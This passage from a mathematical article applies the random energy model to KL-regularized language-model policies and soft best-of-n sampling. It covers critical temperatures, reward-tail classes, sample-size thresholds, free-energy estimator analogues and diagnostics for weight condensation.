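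Drawing more outputs from one policy gives a more precise estimate of that policy's Y, but that Y may be far from the average, 1 − T/T_c. Estimating the average with a standard error of 0.05 at half the critical temperature takes about 33 independent sets of rewards.

Y and the objective also fluctuate together. A formula by Derrida and Mottishaw gives a covariance of 1 − m between Y and ln Z, or a correlation of about 0.78 at half the critical temperature. An exceptionally high best reward raises the objective, and because it is usually far above the other rewards, it also concentrates the policy.

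### Small reward noise changes the winners

Suppose each reward contains an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation d, and someone scores all the outputs again with new errors. The gap between two given outputs then changes by a random amount with standard deviation 2d. The typical gap between the best two is T_c, so errors of about this size are enough to reorder them. Many other outputs score only slightly lower, and any of them may become the new best.

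Under the Poisson process, the chance that the same output has the best reward both times is, for large M, about 65 per cent if d is half of T_c, 40 per cent if d equals T_c, and 12 per cent if d is twice T_c. In the million-state example, T_c is 0.19 and s is 1, so an error with d = T_c makes up less than 4 per cent of the variance of the rewards. The old and new rewards have a correlation of 0.96, yet the output with the best reward changes roughly 60 per cent of the time. The error's share of the variance at d = T_c is 1/(2 ln M), so as the number of outputs grows, a smaller share is enough to change the best output this often.

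Chatterjee (2008), in *Chaos, concentration, and multiple valleys*, proves a general version. If c is the correlation between the old and new rewards, his bound for independent Gaussian rewards is

chance of the same winner ≤ (variance of the best reward) / (s²(1 − c))

For large M, the variance of the best reward is about π²s²/(12 ln M), so the bound goes to zero for any fixed c below 1. Chatterjee calls a system chaotic if an arbitrarily small perturbation moves the maximum to an almost unrelated place once the system is large. He shows that a system is chaotic whenever its expected maximum equals, to leading order, that of independent rewards. Some strongly correlated systems also meet this condition.

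When the errors change, different outputs may hold the weight, but the number of winners and the way they share the weight have the same statistics. Ruzmaikina and Aizenman (2005), in *Characterization of invariant measures at the leading edge for competing particle systems*, study points on a line that move by independent random steps. If the points start as a Poisson process with an exponential density, the steps reorder them and move the whole pattern forward, but the distribution of the gaps stays the same. They also prove that, under mild conditions, mixtures of such processes are the only infinite collections with this property. The new errors therefore don't affect the distribution of Y.

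The theorem also shows how much the top outputs benefit from luck. Errors average zero over all outputs but d²/T_c among the top ones. If d equals T_c, a top output's error averages one standard deviation in its favour. Scoring it again gives a new error that averages zero, so the output typically loses this advantage.

### Changing only the temperature keeps the ranking

If the rewards are fixed and all outputs have the same reference probability, an output with a higher reward is more probable than one with a lower reward at every temperature. Lowering T increases the share of the highest-reward output, which remains the most probable.

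*Temperature chaos in directed polymers* (2026) distinguishes disorder chaos, in which a small change in the random energies changes which states dominate, from temperature chaos, in which a small change in T does the same. The random energy model has disorder chaos but not temperature chaos. Derrida and Mottishaw (2021) calculate the chance that two draws at different temperatures give the same output, and it remains above zero for large M whenever both temperatures are below T_c. For example, a draw at T_c/2 has, on average, about a 63 per cent chance of being the best output, which is the one always drawn at T = 0.

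The ranking is stable only because all outputs start with the same probability. Otherwise, the Gibbs policy ranks them by reward minus T times surprisal, and the order can change with T, as it did for answers B and C in the three-output example. Krzakala and Martin study the equivalent physical problem in *Chaotic temperature dependence in a model of spin glasses*. They give each of 2^N states a random energy and a random entropy, which corresponds to the logarithm of the reference probability. If the spread of the entropies stays fixed as N grows, the leading state changes only a finite number of times in any temperature interval. If the spread grows as a power of N up to √N, the number of changes in any interval grows without limit, so a small change of temperature is enough to replace the leading state when N is large. Surprisals would have a spread of order √N if they were sums of N roughly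 independent contributions, one from each token.

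## How does the shape of the reward distribution change the critical temperature?

For Gaussian rewards, T_c is the inverse of the rate at which the logarithm of the number of states falls at the edge. Other distributions have a different rate there. Suppose again that the reference distribution is uniform over M states with independent rewards, but that the chance of a reward above x now falls, for large x, as

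exp(−x^p)

Reward is measured in units of the tail's own scale. The Gaussian case is p = 2, and a larger p means a thinner tail. The logarithm of the expected number of states above x is ln M − x^p, which reaches zero at the edge, x = (ln M)^(1/p). Its slope there is −p (ln M)^(1 − 1/p), so near the top the density of rewards grows by a factor of e for every drop of

gap = 1 / (p (ln M)^(1 − 1/p))

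This gap is also the average difference between the best and second-best rewards. *Universality Classes for Extreme Value Statistics* (Bouchaud and Mézard, 1997) shows that rewards near the top follow the same pattern for every p when measured in units of the gap. The gap is 1/(p ln M) of the edge, which for a million states is 3.6 per cent if p = 2 and 14 per cent if p = ½. The gap equals the critical temperature only when p is at least 1.

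### Tails thinner than exponential

At temperature T, the logarithm of the total weight near reward x is

ln M − x^p + x/T

For p above 1 this curve is concave, with a single peak at x = (1/(pT))^(1/(p − 1)). The peak moves steadily upwards as T falls and reaches the edge when T equals the gap, so T_c is the gap. The results on shares from the Gaussian case also hold here. In particular, Bouchaud and Mézard find an average Y of 1 − T/T_c below T_c for every p above 1.

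T_c falls as the number of outputs M grows, and it falls faster when the tail is thinner. Going from a million outputs to a trillion doubles ln M, which lowers T_c by 21 per cent for p = 1.5, 29 per cent for p = 2 and 41 per cent for p = 4. Adding enough outputs at a fixed temperature therefore undoes condensation, because the new outputs fill the gaps between the best ones.

The exponent also affects how quickly the policy narrows above T_c. To leading order, its entropy is

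ln M · [1 − (T_c/T)^(p/(p − 1))]

At 1.1 times T_c, the policy's entropy is 12 per cent of ln M for p = 4, 17 per cent for Gaussian rewards and 65 per cent for p = 1.1. As p approaches 1, the policy keeps almost all its entropy as the temperature falls to just above T_c, then loses it over a very small temperature range.

### Exponential tails

For p = 1 the curve is a straight line, ln M + x(1/T − 1). It slopes downwards above T = 1, where the weight is on the bulk of ordinary rewards, and upwards below T = 1, where the weight is at the edge. T_c is therefore 1, the scale of the tail, for any M. Increasing M from a million to a trillion moves the edge from 13.8 to 27.6, but the best output still leads the second best by 1 on average.

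Jana (2005), in *Exponential Random Energy Model*, proves this for rewards with a two-sided exponential distribution. The top rewards form a Poisson process with an exponential density, and below T_c the shares of the weight converge to the Poisson–Dirichlet distribution PD(T, 0), so the average of Y is 1 − T.

Y therefore rises gradually from zero, but the mean reward jumps. If the rewards have a one-sided exponential distribution and M is large, the mean reward above T_c is T/(T − 1), which doesn't depend on M. It is 2 at T = 2 and 11 at T = 1.1. Below T_c, the mean reward is close to ln M, so the ratio of the mean reward to ln M jumps from 0 to 1 as T falls through T_c.

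### Tails heavier than exponential

For p below 1 the curve is convex, so it has a trough between the bulk and the edge. The total weight of the bulk is about M, and a state at the edge has weight exp((ln M)^(1/p)/T). These are equal at

T_c = (ln M)^(1/p − 1)

As T falls below this value, the weight jumps from the bulk of the reward distribution to the top, skipping the rewards in between. Bouchaud and Mézard classify this as a first-order transition, with a jump in the entropy.

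The KL-regularized objective gives the same result. For p above 1, the highest mean reward available at a given KL divergence is, to leading order, KL^(1/p), a curve of diminishing returns. For p below 1 that curve has increasing returns, and a simple mixture does better. A policy that gives the best output with probability ε, and otherwise copies the reference distribution, has a KL divergence of about ε ln M and a mean reward of about ε (ln M)^(1/p), which is T_c times the KL. The objective is then

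(T_c − T) · KL

and the optimum is no divergence at all above T_c and the maximum divergence below it. No temperature gives a policy in the middle. With p = ½ and 10^100 states, T_c is about 230. Just above it the mean reward is close to the reference average, and just below it the mean reward is about 53,000.

The average of Y also jumps, from 0 to 1 − p, as the temperature falls below T_c. The gap is now T_c/p, which is larger than T_c, so the shares depend on the ratio pT/T_c, which approaches p just below T_c. For p = ½, the policy just below T_c is as concentrated as a Gaussian one at half its critical temperature. Between T_c and T_c/p, the best rewards are far enough apart for a few outputs to hold most of the weight among the top outputs, but the bulk still has more weight than all the top outputs combined.

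At finite M the jump is spread over a range of temperatures. The odds of sampling an output at the edge rather than in the bulk are about M^(T_c/T − 1). For a million states, these odds rise from 1:9 to 9:1 as T falls from 1.19 T_c to 0.86 T_c. The relative width of the jump shrinks as 1/ln M, faster than the width of the Gaussian transition, which shrinks as 1/√(ln M).

If rewards have a power-law tail, where the chance of a reward above x is x^(−a), the best reward among M states is of order M^(1/a), and its lead over the second best is of the same order. With a = 2 and a million states, the best reward is typically about 1,200 and leads by a few hundred. At T = 1, the state with the best reward therefore has practically all the weight.

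This holds at any fixed temperature once M is large enough. The chance that exp(r/T) exceeds v is (T ln v)^(−a), and doubling a large v hardly changes it. Mathematicians call such a tail slowly varying. The largest term in a sum of independent positive variables with no upper bound accounts for the whole sum in the limit if and only if their tail is slowly varying. This classical result goes back to Donald Darling in 1952 and is stated in *Subsequential Version of Breiman's Conjecture* (Pavlenkov, 2026). Reward tails of the form exp(−x^p) with p below 1 also make the tail of exp(r/T) slowly varying. Pavlenkov constructs a borderline tail for which the largest term accounts for the whole sum in the limit along one sequence of sample sizes but not along all of them, so the limit need not exist for every distribution.

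If T rises with M, a power-law reward distribution still has a transition, which occurs when T equals the best reward divided by ln M. At that temperature, the gap between the best and second-best rewards is much larger than T, so Y jumps from 0 to nearly 1 as T falls. The transition temperature stays random even for large M because it depends on a single reward, the best one. For a = 2, its upper quartile across random draws of the rewards is 2.2 times its lower quartile.

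### Rewards with a maximum

Many rewards have an upper limit. If the rewards of all M outputs lie within a range of width D, no output can have a share above exp(D/T)/M, which goes to zero as M grows at any fixed T. A fixed number of outputs can therefore dominate only if T falls as M grows.

The temperature at which a few outputs hold most of the probability depends on how many outputs score close to the maximum. Suppose the chance of a reward within x of the maximum is proportional to x^a, as it is when the density is smooth there (a = 1 for a uniform distribution). The gaps between the best of M rewards are then of order M^(−1/a), and so is this temperature. For a million rewards spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the effective number of outputs, 1/Y, is about 2MT at low temperature, or 20,000 at T = 0.01. It falls to 10 at a temperature of about 0.000005.

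For this class of reward distributions, the number of outputs in use falls in proportion to T^a, so there is no critical temperature. In *Limit theorems for random exponentials*, Grabchak and Molchanov (2018) derive the limiting distributions of the total weight and the largest weight for this class. Jana and Rao note a related case without a phase transition, in which no energy is negative. In their examples, most energies lie near zero on the relevant scale, so most states are already near the optimum.

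A maximum does not rule out a transition if the states near it are rare enough. Suppose the chance of a reward within x of the maximum is exp(−x^(−k)). The counting argument then gives a gradual transition at

T_c = 1 / (k (ln M)^(1 + 1/k))

For k = 1 this is 0.005 for a million states and 0.001 for a trillion.

Condensation can also occur when each reward is the sum of many bounded parts. Kabluchko (2018), in *Limiting Distributions for Sums of Independent Random Products*, works out an example in which each reward is the sum of n independent parts, each the logarithm of a uniform random number between 0 and 1. The maximum reward is 0, but a reward near 0 requires every part to be near its own maximum. At T = 1, the system is condensed when the number of states M is below a critical value given by ln M = n(ln 2 − ½), or about 0.19n. For n = 100, the critical value is about 240 million states,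 and the best reward among that many states is about −50.

The threshold of 0.19 nats per part is exactly the KL divergence between a part's distribution after reweighting by exp(r/T) and its original distribution. Kabluchko proves the corresponding formula for any distribution of the parts for which the average of exp(r/T) is finite at every temperature. Comparing the KL divergence with ln M, which gave the Gaussian threshold, therefore also works for this much wider class of rewards.

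### The cases side by side

The formulas are leading-order results for large M.

| Upper tail | T_c | T_c as M grows | Best output's share at fixed T as M grows | Onset of condensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(−x^p), p > 1 | 1/(p (ln M)^(1 − 1/p)) | Falls slowly | Goes to 0 | Gradual |
| exp(−x) | 1 | Constant | Goes to 0 if T > 1, stays random if T < 1 | Y gradual, mean reward abrupt |
| exp(−x^p), p < 1 | (ln M)^(1/p − 1) | Rises slowly | Goes to 1 | Abrupt: average Y jumps to 1 − p |
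| x^(−a) | About M^(1/a)/ln M, random | Rises fast | Goes to 1 | Abrupt: Y jumps to 1 |
| Maximum, exp(−x^(−k)) within x of it | 1/(k (ln M)^(1 + 1/k)) | Falls slowly | Goes to 0 | Gradual |
| Maximum, x^a within x of it | None; a few outputs dominate near M^(−1/a) | Not applicable | Goes to 0 | Gradual, no threshold |

The fixed-temperature column follows from theorems that Nguyen (2018) collects in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples with Regularly Varying Tail*. The largest term's share of a sum goes to zero exactly when the terms have a finite mean. Here the terms are the weights exp(r/T), whose mean is finite at every T for rewards with a maximum or with p above 1, and infinite at every T for rewards with p below 1 or a power-law tail. For exponential rewards, the mean is finite only above T = 1. Below T = 1, the ratio of the total weight to the largest weight averages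 1/(1 − T), which is 2 at T = 0.5 and 10 at T = 0.9.

### The central limit theorem fails at twice the critical temperature

*Limit theorems for sums of random exponentials* (Ben Arous, Bogachev and Molchanov, 2005) studies the total weight as M grows and T falls together. It covers tails with p above 1 and distributions with a maximum reward and exponentially few states near it, and finds the same two thresholds for both. The law of large numbers, which says that the total weight divided by its average tends to 1, holds above T_c and fails below it, in agreement with the counting argument. The central limit theorem, which says that the fluctuations are Gaussian, already fails below 2T_c.

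Below 2T_c, the fluctuations instead follow a stable law, which is a limiting distribution for sums of heavy-tailed variables. The probability of a fluctuation larger than v falls as v^(−T/T_c), the same power law that describes the individual weights.

The factor of 2 comes from the variance, which depends on the squared weights. Squaring exp(r/T) gives exp(r/(T/2)), the weight at half the temperature, so the squared weights condense at T = 2T_c. The thresholds are easier to see for exponential rewards, where exp(r/T) has an infinite mean for T ≤ 1 and an infinite variance for T ≤ 2.

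*Limit Theorems for the Alloy-type Random Energy Model* (Molchanov and Panov, 2018) restates the result that the total weight of a Gaussian system tends to half its average at T_c. This happens because half of the bell curve of weight lies beyond the edge at that temperature. At 2T_c, half of the bell curve of squared weights lies beyond the edge, so the fluctuations are still Gaussian but have half the expected variance.

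Non-Gaussian fluctuations in Z are therefore not evidence of condensation, and neither is a large variance. At 1.5 T_c, a policy over a million Gaussian rewards still spreads its probability over about 2,000 states, even though a few unusually high rewards determine most of the variation in Z. To leading order, that variation is M^(−(1 − T_c/T)²) times the average Z, or about 20 per cent here.

When the rewards come from a mixture of distributions, the law of large numbers can also fail before the policy condenses. Molchanov and Panov analyse mixtures of two Gaussian populations. Suppose half of a million rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other half have mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. To leading order, the wide population alone would condense at T = 0.19 and the narrow one alone at T = 0.095. By their formula, the law of large numbers fails at T = 0.125, where extremely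 rare high rewards from the wide population begin to dominate the expected total weight. A typical set of rewards contains none of these, and nearly all the weight is on the narrow population, whose largest reward is higher (about 5.6 against 5.3). The policy stays spread over many of the narrow population's outputs until T falls to about 0.095.

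## What happens when a finite number of samples is reweighted by reward?

A developer can also use a reward without training the model. In best-of-n sampling, the reference model generates n outputs for a prompt, the reward function scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the last step with a random choice, in which output i has probability

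w_i = exp(r_i/T) / Σ exp(r_j/T)

The sum runs over the n outputs. As T goes to zero, this soft best-of-n becomes plain best-of-n. At very high T, it returns an ordinary sample from the reference model.

The n outputs are a random energy model with n states. Independent rewards were an assumption in the original model, but here they follow from the sampling. Independent draws have independent rewards even if the reward function gives similar scores to similar outputs. If the rewards of the reference model's outputs have a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation s, the critical temperature of the pool is therefore

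T_c = s / √(2 ln n)

| Outputs drawn | T_c | Average best reward above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.42 s | 1.77 s |
| 64 | 0.35 s | 2.34 s |
| 1,000 | 0.27 s | 3.24 s |

The distribution only has to be Gaussian over the range of rewards in the pool, which extends a little over three standard deviations from the mean for 1,000 draws.

### Below T_c, soft best-of-n is close to best-of-n

Suppose s = 1 and the rewards of 16 outputs equal the average values of 16 ranked Gaussian draws. The highest reward is then 1.77, the second highest 1.28 and the third 0.99.

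| T | Probability of the best output | 1/Y | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 8.3 | 0.79 |
| 0.42 (T_c) | 57% | 2.7 | 1.40 |
| 0.21 | 87% | 1.3 | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.02 | 1.76 |

At half the critical temperature T_c, the mean reward is already within 0.08 of the pool's best, 1.77, so lowering T further can add almost nothing. The transition is very gradual for such a small pool, and at T_c the mean reward can still be raised somewhat by lowering T. Raising it above 1.77 requires drawing more outputs.

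Soft best-of-n is also equivalent to best-of-n with noisy scores. Adding independent Gumbel noise of scale T to each reward and picking the sample with the highest total selects sample i with probability exactly w_i. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.28 T, and it rarely changes the winner when that is much smaller than the gap between the best two rewards.

The weight condenses onto a few outputs in one pool of n samples, but the next pool contains different outputs. At any temperature, soft best-of-n can make an output at most n times as probable as it is under the reference model, because the output must be among the n draws. An answer with a surprisal of 139 nats therefore remains extremely improbable even with a million draws. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* cites an upper bound of ln n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model, which is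 3.2 nats for n = 64. Repeated runs can therefore produce a wide variety of outputs even if each pool is frozen, whereas a frozen Gibbs policy gives the same few outputs every time.

### The number of samples that a temperature requires

Soft best-of-n approximates the Gibbs policy at the same temperature, and the approximation becomes exact as n grows. A good approximation needs about exp(KL) samples, by the importance-sampling theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis, where KL is the divergence of the Gibbs policy from the reference model. For Gaussian rewards, T equals T_c at this number of samples.

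| T | KL divergence (nats) | Samples, exp(KL) |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 s | 2 | 7 |
| 0.25 s | 8 | 3,000 |
| 0.2 s | 12.5 | 270,000 |
| 0.1 s | 50 | 5 × 10²¹ |

Halving the temperature quadruples the KL divergence, so it raises the required number of samples to the fourth power.

The theorem bounds the error on both sides of this threshold. Let ρ(y) be the ratio of the Gibbs probability of y to its reference probability. With exp(KL + t) samples, the average error in estimating the mean of a function under the Gibbs policy is at most the function's root-mean-square size times

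e^(−t/4) + 2 √(chance that ln ρ > KL + t/2)

where the chance is for an output drawn from the Gibbs policy. The error is small once t is well above the typical fluctuations of ln ρ. With exp(KL − t) samples, the estimate fails for at least some functions.

The cut-off is sharp only on a logarithmic scale. For Gaussian rewards, ln ρ has a standard deviation of s/T, or √(2 KL). At T = 0.1 s, this standard deviation is 10 nats, a fifth of the KL divergence, but it corresponds to a factor of 22,000 in the number of samples.

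A second version of the theorem divides the weights by their sum, so its estimate is exactly the function's mean under soft best-of-n for that pool. This version shows how badly the approximation fails with too few samples. Suppose s = 1, T = 0.1 and the pool contains a million outputs. The Gibbs policy gives outputs with a reward below 8.19 only 3.5 per cent of the probability. In all but at most one in about 70 million such pools, every output has a reward below 8.19, so soft best-of-n gives these outputs all of the probability.

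The starting model need not be the reference model. For Gaussian rewards, the formula of Chatterjee and Diaconis for sampling from one Gibbs distribution to represent another gives a KL divergence of

s²(1/T − 1/T₀)²/2

where T₀ is the temperature of the policy that generates the samples. Reaching T = 0.1 s from a policy trained to T₀ = 0.2 s takes about 270,000 samples instead of 5 × 10²¹. The selection step then uses a temperature of 0.2 s, because the inverse temperatures add.

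*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) uses the REM to derive the same threshold for image-generating models that reweight their training data. The entropy of the weights falls to zero once a KL divergence reaches the logarithm of the number of data points.

### Why variance gives a stricter condition

Many guarantees for reweighted samples use the variance of the weights instead of the KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence of the Gibbs policy from soft best-of-n is at most

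ln(1 + C/n)

where C is the variance of exp(r/T) divided by the square of its mean. At a fixed temperature the bound falls as 1/n, and the paper shows that this rate is the best possible in general. For rewards between 0 and 1, a divergence of at most ε is certain if T is at least 1/ln(1 + 4nε). With 64 samples and ε = 0.1, this means T ≥ 0.30.

For Gaussian rewards, C is about exp(s²/T²), or exp(2 KL), so the guarantee needs many more than exp(2 KL) samples. As T falls, the guarantee stops being useful at around 1.41 T_c, before the pool freezes. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) explains that rare, very large weights dominate the variance but have less influence on the KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the weights. For exponential rewards at T = 1.5, the variance is infinite but the KL divergence is only 0.9 nats.

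In *Fundamental Limits for Weighted Empirical Approximations of Tilted Distributions*, Iyer, Mandal and colleagues (2025) compare n with C + 1. They prove that when rewards have a maximum and a power-law density near it, the required number of samples grows only as a power of 1/T. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, n has to be large compared with 1/T, so at T = 0.01 a thousand samples are enough for a fair approximation. When n is comparable to 1/T, the number of samples close enough to the maximum to matter follows a Poisson distribution. With far fewer samples, nearly all the weight falls on the best one.

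For unbounded rewards, including Gaussian ones, Iyer and colleagues find that C grows faster than any power of 1/T. They also state informally that the best sample dominates the weight whenever n is far below C. This is wrong for Gaussian rewards when n is between exp(KL) and exp(2 KL), because the number of samples near the centre of the bell curve of weight still grows without limit. At T = 0.25 s, for instance, exp(KL) is about 3,000 and C is about 9 million, so a pool of a million samples falls in this range, and its best output typically has only about a tenth of the weight.

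### The same transition in free-energy measurements

Experimental physicists encountered this problem when they measured free energies by pulling on single molecules. The work W varies from one pull to the next, and some of it dissipates as heat. The Jarzynski equality relates these measurements to the free-energy difference ΔF between the initial and final equilibrium states:

average of exp(−W) = exp(−ΔF)

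Energies are in units of the thermal energy, kT. Estimating ΔF from n pulls means averaging n random exponentials and taking the logarithm. The negative of the work corresponds to the reward, and the temperature is 1.

Palassini and Ritort (2011), in *Improving free-energy estimates from unidirectional work measurements*, mapped this estimator onto the random energy model. If the work is Gaussian and the mean dissipated work is D, the threshold is n = exp(D), which is again T = T_c. Above it, the bias vanishes to leading order. Below it, a few measurements dominate the average, and the estimate of ΔF is too high by

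D · (1 − √(ln n / D))²

In *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences*, Suárez, Silbey and Oppenheim (2011) calculate that an unbiased estimate takes 149 measurements when D is 5, about 22,000 when D is 10, and 485 million when D is 20. They find the same transition for the sudden compression of an ideal gas, where each particle contributes separately to the total work. For one strength of compression, 10 measurements are enough for up to 21 particles, and 10,000 are enough for up to 84. The largest manageable system grows only with the logarithm of the number of measurements.

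Palassini and Ritort tested the theory on DNA hairpins, short strands that fold back on themselves. They unfolded and refolded each hairpin repeatedly with optical tweezers, and combined the work measured in both directions to get a reference value of ΔF. For one hairpin, refolding dissipated 14.8 kT on average, which puts the threshold at about 2.7 million measurements. With 289 measurements, the estimate was off by 5.1 ± 0.6 kT. The leading-order formula gives 2.2 kT, while their formula with finite-n corrections gives about 4.7 kT. After they subtracted the predicted bias, their estimates for this hairpin agreed with the reference value within statistical error from as few as five measurements.

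For another hairpin, whose work distribution was far from Gaussian, the corrected estimate depended strongly on the assumed shape of the tail. Soft best-of-n has the same limitation, since a small pool provides little information about rewards beyond its maximum.

### More samples or a lower temperature?

Temperature limits the reward above T_c, where extra samples add little, while the number of samples limits it below T_c. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, solve a model in which both effects are explicit. A Bayesian linear regression generates k predictions, and a judge scores each one by its negative squared distance from the judge's own prediction. A softmax over these scores at temperature T then selects one prediction.

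With k samples at high temperature, the leading effect of the reward on the prediction error is proportional to 1 − 1/k, so ten samples give 90 per cent of the effect of an unlimited number. At zero temperature with a perfect judge, the error falls as 1/k², because the closest of the k predictions typically misses the target by a distance of order 1/k. These rewards have a maximum, and the probability that a reward lies within x of it is proportional to √x, so the pool has no critical temperature. A few predictions dominate once the temperature T falls to order 1/k².

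When the judge is inaccurate, the model has a best temperature at fixed k and can have a best finite k. Halder and Pehlevan found similar optima when Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a small DeepSeek model answered school mathematics problems and other language models scored the answers. Selecting more strongly on a flawed reward can therefore make the chosen outputs worse, as *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) also shows.

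### Checking a pool for condensation

The participation ratio is easy to compute from the rewards that soft best-of-n already uses:

1/Y = (Σ exp(r_i/T))² / Σ exp(2r_i/T)

Statisticians call this number the effective sample size. Subtracting the largest reward from every reward before computing the weights avoids numerical overflow and leaves the result unchanged. Copies of the same output in the pool should be merged and their weights added before computing Y.

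For large Gaussian pools, 1/Y is about n exp(−s²/T²) when T is well above 2T_c, and about 2√n at 2T_c. It drops to a few near T_c. With 1,000 samples, for example, 1/Y should be around 60 at T = 0.54s. If 1/Y is close to 1, the procedure is effectively best-of-n. Since Y varies greatly between frozen pools, an average over many pools is more informative than a single value.

Each type of prompt needs its own check, because the spread of rewards, s, may differ between types. With 64 samples and T = 0.2, the weight concentrates on a few samples when s exceeds 0.58 and stays spread over many when s is much smaller.

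Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend a closely related check, the largest single share of the weight, averaged over repeated pools, and suggest 0.01 as a possible threshold. Y lies between the largest share and its square, so a largest share below 0.01 implies that 1/Y is above 100. No pool of 64 can meet this threshold, because its largest share is at least 1/64.

They warn against using the estimated variance of the unnormalized average instead of the largest share. In their example, the samples come from 100 fair coin flips and the target is a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The estimated standard deviation is fairly small even when the actual error is large, because the samples that would show the variance are missing. The largest share correctly shows that small pools are inadequate.

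Even the largest share can be misleading, as can 1/Y. Chatterjee and Diaconis justify their check for Gibbs distributions only if there is no first-order transition between the sampling and target temperatures. Reward tails heavier than exponential can produce such a transition, in which the weight jumps from ordinary outputs to extremely rare ones. Their counterexample has the same structure. Suppose a model has a million equally likely outputs, and one has a high enough reward to hold half of the Gibbs policy's weight, while the rest have equal rewards. A pool of 1,000 samples misses that output 99.9 per cent of the time, and the weights in the pool are then equal.

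## What does the random energy model predict for a language model as the KL penalty shrinks?

If rewards are Gaussian and unrelated to the reference model's probabilities, the Gibbs policy condenses at

T_c = s / √(2H)

Here s is the standard deviation of the reward over the reference model's outputs for one prompt, and H is the entropy of those outputs in nats. With H = 200 and s = 1, T_c is 0.05. At that temperature the policy is 200 nats from the reference model, and its rewards are 20 standard deviations above the reference model's average. Nobody has checked whether any reward function is still Gaussian that far out, so the formula is more useful for understanding how the critical temperature varies than for calculating its value for a real model.

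A pool of n samples freezes at a temperature that depends on ln n. A trained policy can produce any output that the reference model can, so H replaces ln n.

### Translating the terms

| Random energy model | KL-regularized policy |
|---|---|
| State | Whole output |
| Energy | Minus the reward |
| Temperature | KL penalty coefficient, T |
| Equal weights before the energies act | Reference probabilities |
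| Logarithm of the number of states, ln M | Entropy of the reference model, H |
| One random set of energies | One reward function applied to one prompt |

The first four rows are standard. Tan and Hong treat the reward as negative energy and the reference model as the base measure, as does *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026). The latter adds that behaviour can change suddenly when the KL coefficient crosses a threshold, because probability moves quickly to previously unlikely outputs. The random energy model gives a formula for such a threshold when there are very many possible outputs.

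The entropy in the fifth row is for whole responses. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes this from next-token entropy, which training logs usually show. Response entropy is the sum of the next-token entropies along an output, averaged over outputs. For example, *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains models to write database queries, reports a policy entropy of about 0.40 at the start of a run. If that is in nats per token, a response entropy of 200 nats corresponds to about 500 tokens.

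H is much smaller than the logarithm of the number of possible strings. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are e^5756 strings of 500 tokens, but nearly all of them are gibberish with negligible reference probability. Setting H to 5,756 instead of 200 would lower T_c from 0.05 to 0.009.

It also matters that each state is a whole output, because a method that works token by token may have a different optimum. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, compares the Gibbs policy over responses with the policy from solving a separate KL-regularized problem for each next token. The two policies agree only under a special condition on the normalizing constants.

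### The critical temperature of a non-uniform reference model

The derivation sorts outputs by surprisal. Let c(u) be the logarithm of the number of outputs with surprisal near u. Each has reference probability e^(−u), so together they have probability

exp(c(u) − u)

For long outputs, nearly all of the reference probability is on outputs with surprisal close to H. There are therefore about e^H of these typical outputs, and c(H) is about H.

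Outputs with the same surprisal have the same reference probability, so each group is an ordinary random energy model with e^(c(u)) states. Until a group freezes, its total weight under the Gibbs policy is

exp(c(u) − u + s²/(2T²))

The last term is the same for every group because the rewards are independent of surprisal. The typical outputs therefore keep nearly all of the weight as T falls. Smaller groups freeze earlier, but freezing only lowers a group's weight below this expression, so their weight can't exceed the typical group's. The typical group freezes when s²/(2T²) reaches H, which gives the formula for T_c.

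This follows from the counting argument and is not a published theorem about language models, but physicists have solved a special case. Merhav (2008), in *The Random Energy Model in a Magnetic Field and Joint Source–Channel Coding*, adds a magnetic field that favours spins pointing up. Without the random energies, each spin would be an independent biased coin flip, like a reference model that chooses every token independently from two options. Merhav groups the configurations by their number of up spins and finds a freezing condition that becomes T_c = s/√(2H) in the notation used here. Bovier and Klimovsky (2008), in *Fluctuations of the partition function in the GREM with external field*, prove rigorously both this result and that the top states form a Poisson process with an exponential density, as they do without a field.

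In Merhav's model, a stronger field raises the critical temperature because it leaves fewer configurations with significant weight. Similarly, a more predictable reference model should lead to freezing at a higher temperature. A prompt with a response entropy of 50 nats freezes at twice the temperature of one with 200 nats.

### Below T_c, the winners become less typical

With a non-uniform reference model, lowering T can change which outputs are most likely under the policy, because the policy ranks outputs by reward minus T times surprisal. As T falls, surprisal matters less, so the top-ranked outputs shift towards those that are less likely under the reference model. There are more of these outputs, so the highest reward among them is higher.

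The best reward in a frozen group is about s√(2c(u)), so the winning surprisal is the one that maximizes

s√(2c(u)) − T·u

Suppose the reference model writes 615 tokens and chooses each one independently from two options, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Its entropy is 200 nats. With s = 1, the leading-order results are:

| T | Share of rare tokens in the winners | Surprisal of the winners | Reward |
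|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (T_c) | 10% | 200 | 20.0 |
| 0.025 | 20% | 339 | 24.9 |
| Near 0 | 50% | 741 | 29.2 |

Near zero temperature, the output with the most weight looks like a string of fair coin flips. For a real model, it would look like tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary, if the reward function scored nonsense as highly as ordinary text. The assumption that reward is independent of reference probability is therefore much more doubtful below T_c than above it.

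In Merhav's model, the temperature divides both the random energy and the energy from the field, so the proportion of up spins in the frozen states stays constant below T_c instead of drifting in this way. In a KL-regularized policy, T divides only the reward, which is equivalent to a field that shrinks in proportion to T.

Because of the drift, the reward doesn't level off completely at T_c. If V is the variance of the surprisal under the reference model, the rate at which the reward rises as T falls drops at T_c by a factor of

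V / (V + 2H)

When all typical outputs have the same surprisal, V is zero and the reward stops rising, as in the uniform model. In the two-option example V is 267, so just below T_c the reward still rises at 40 per cent of its previous rate. The KL divergence also keeps growing and passes H, because to leading order it equals the surprisal of the winning outputs.

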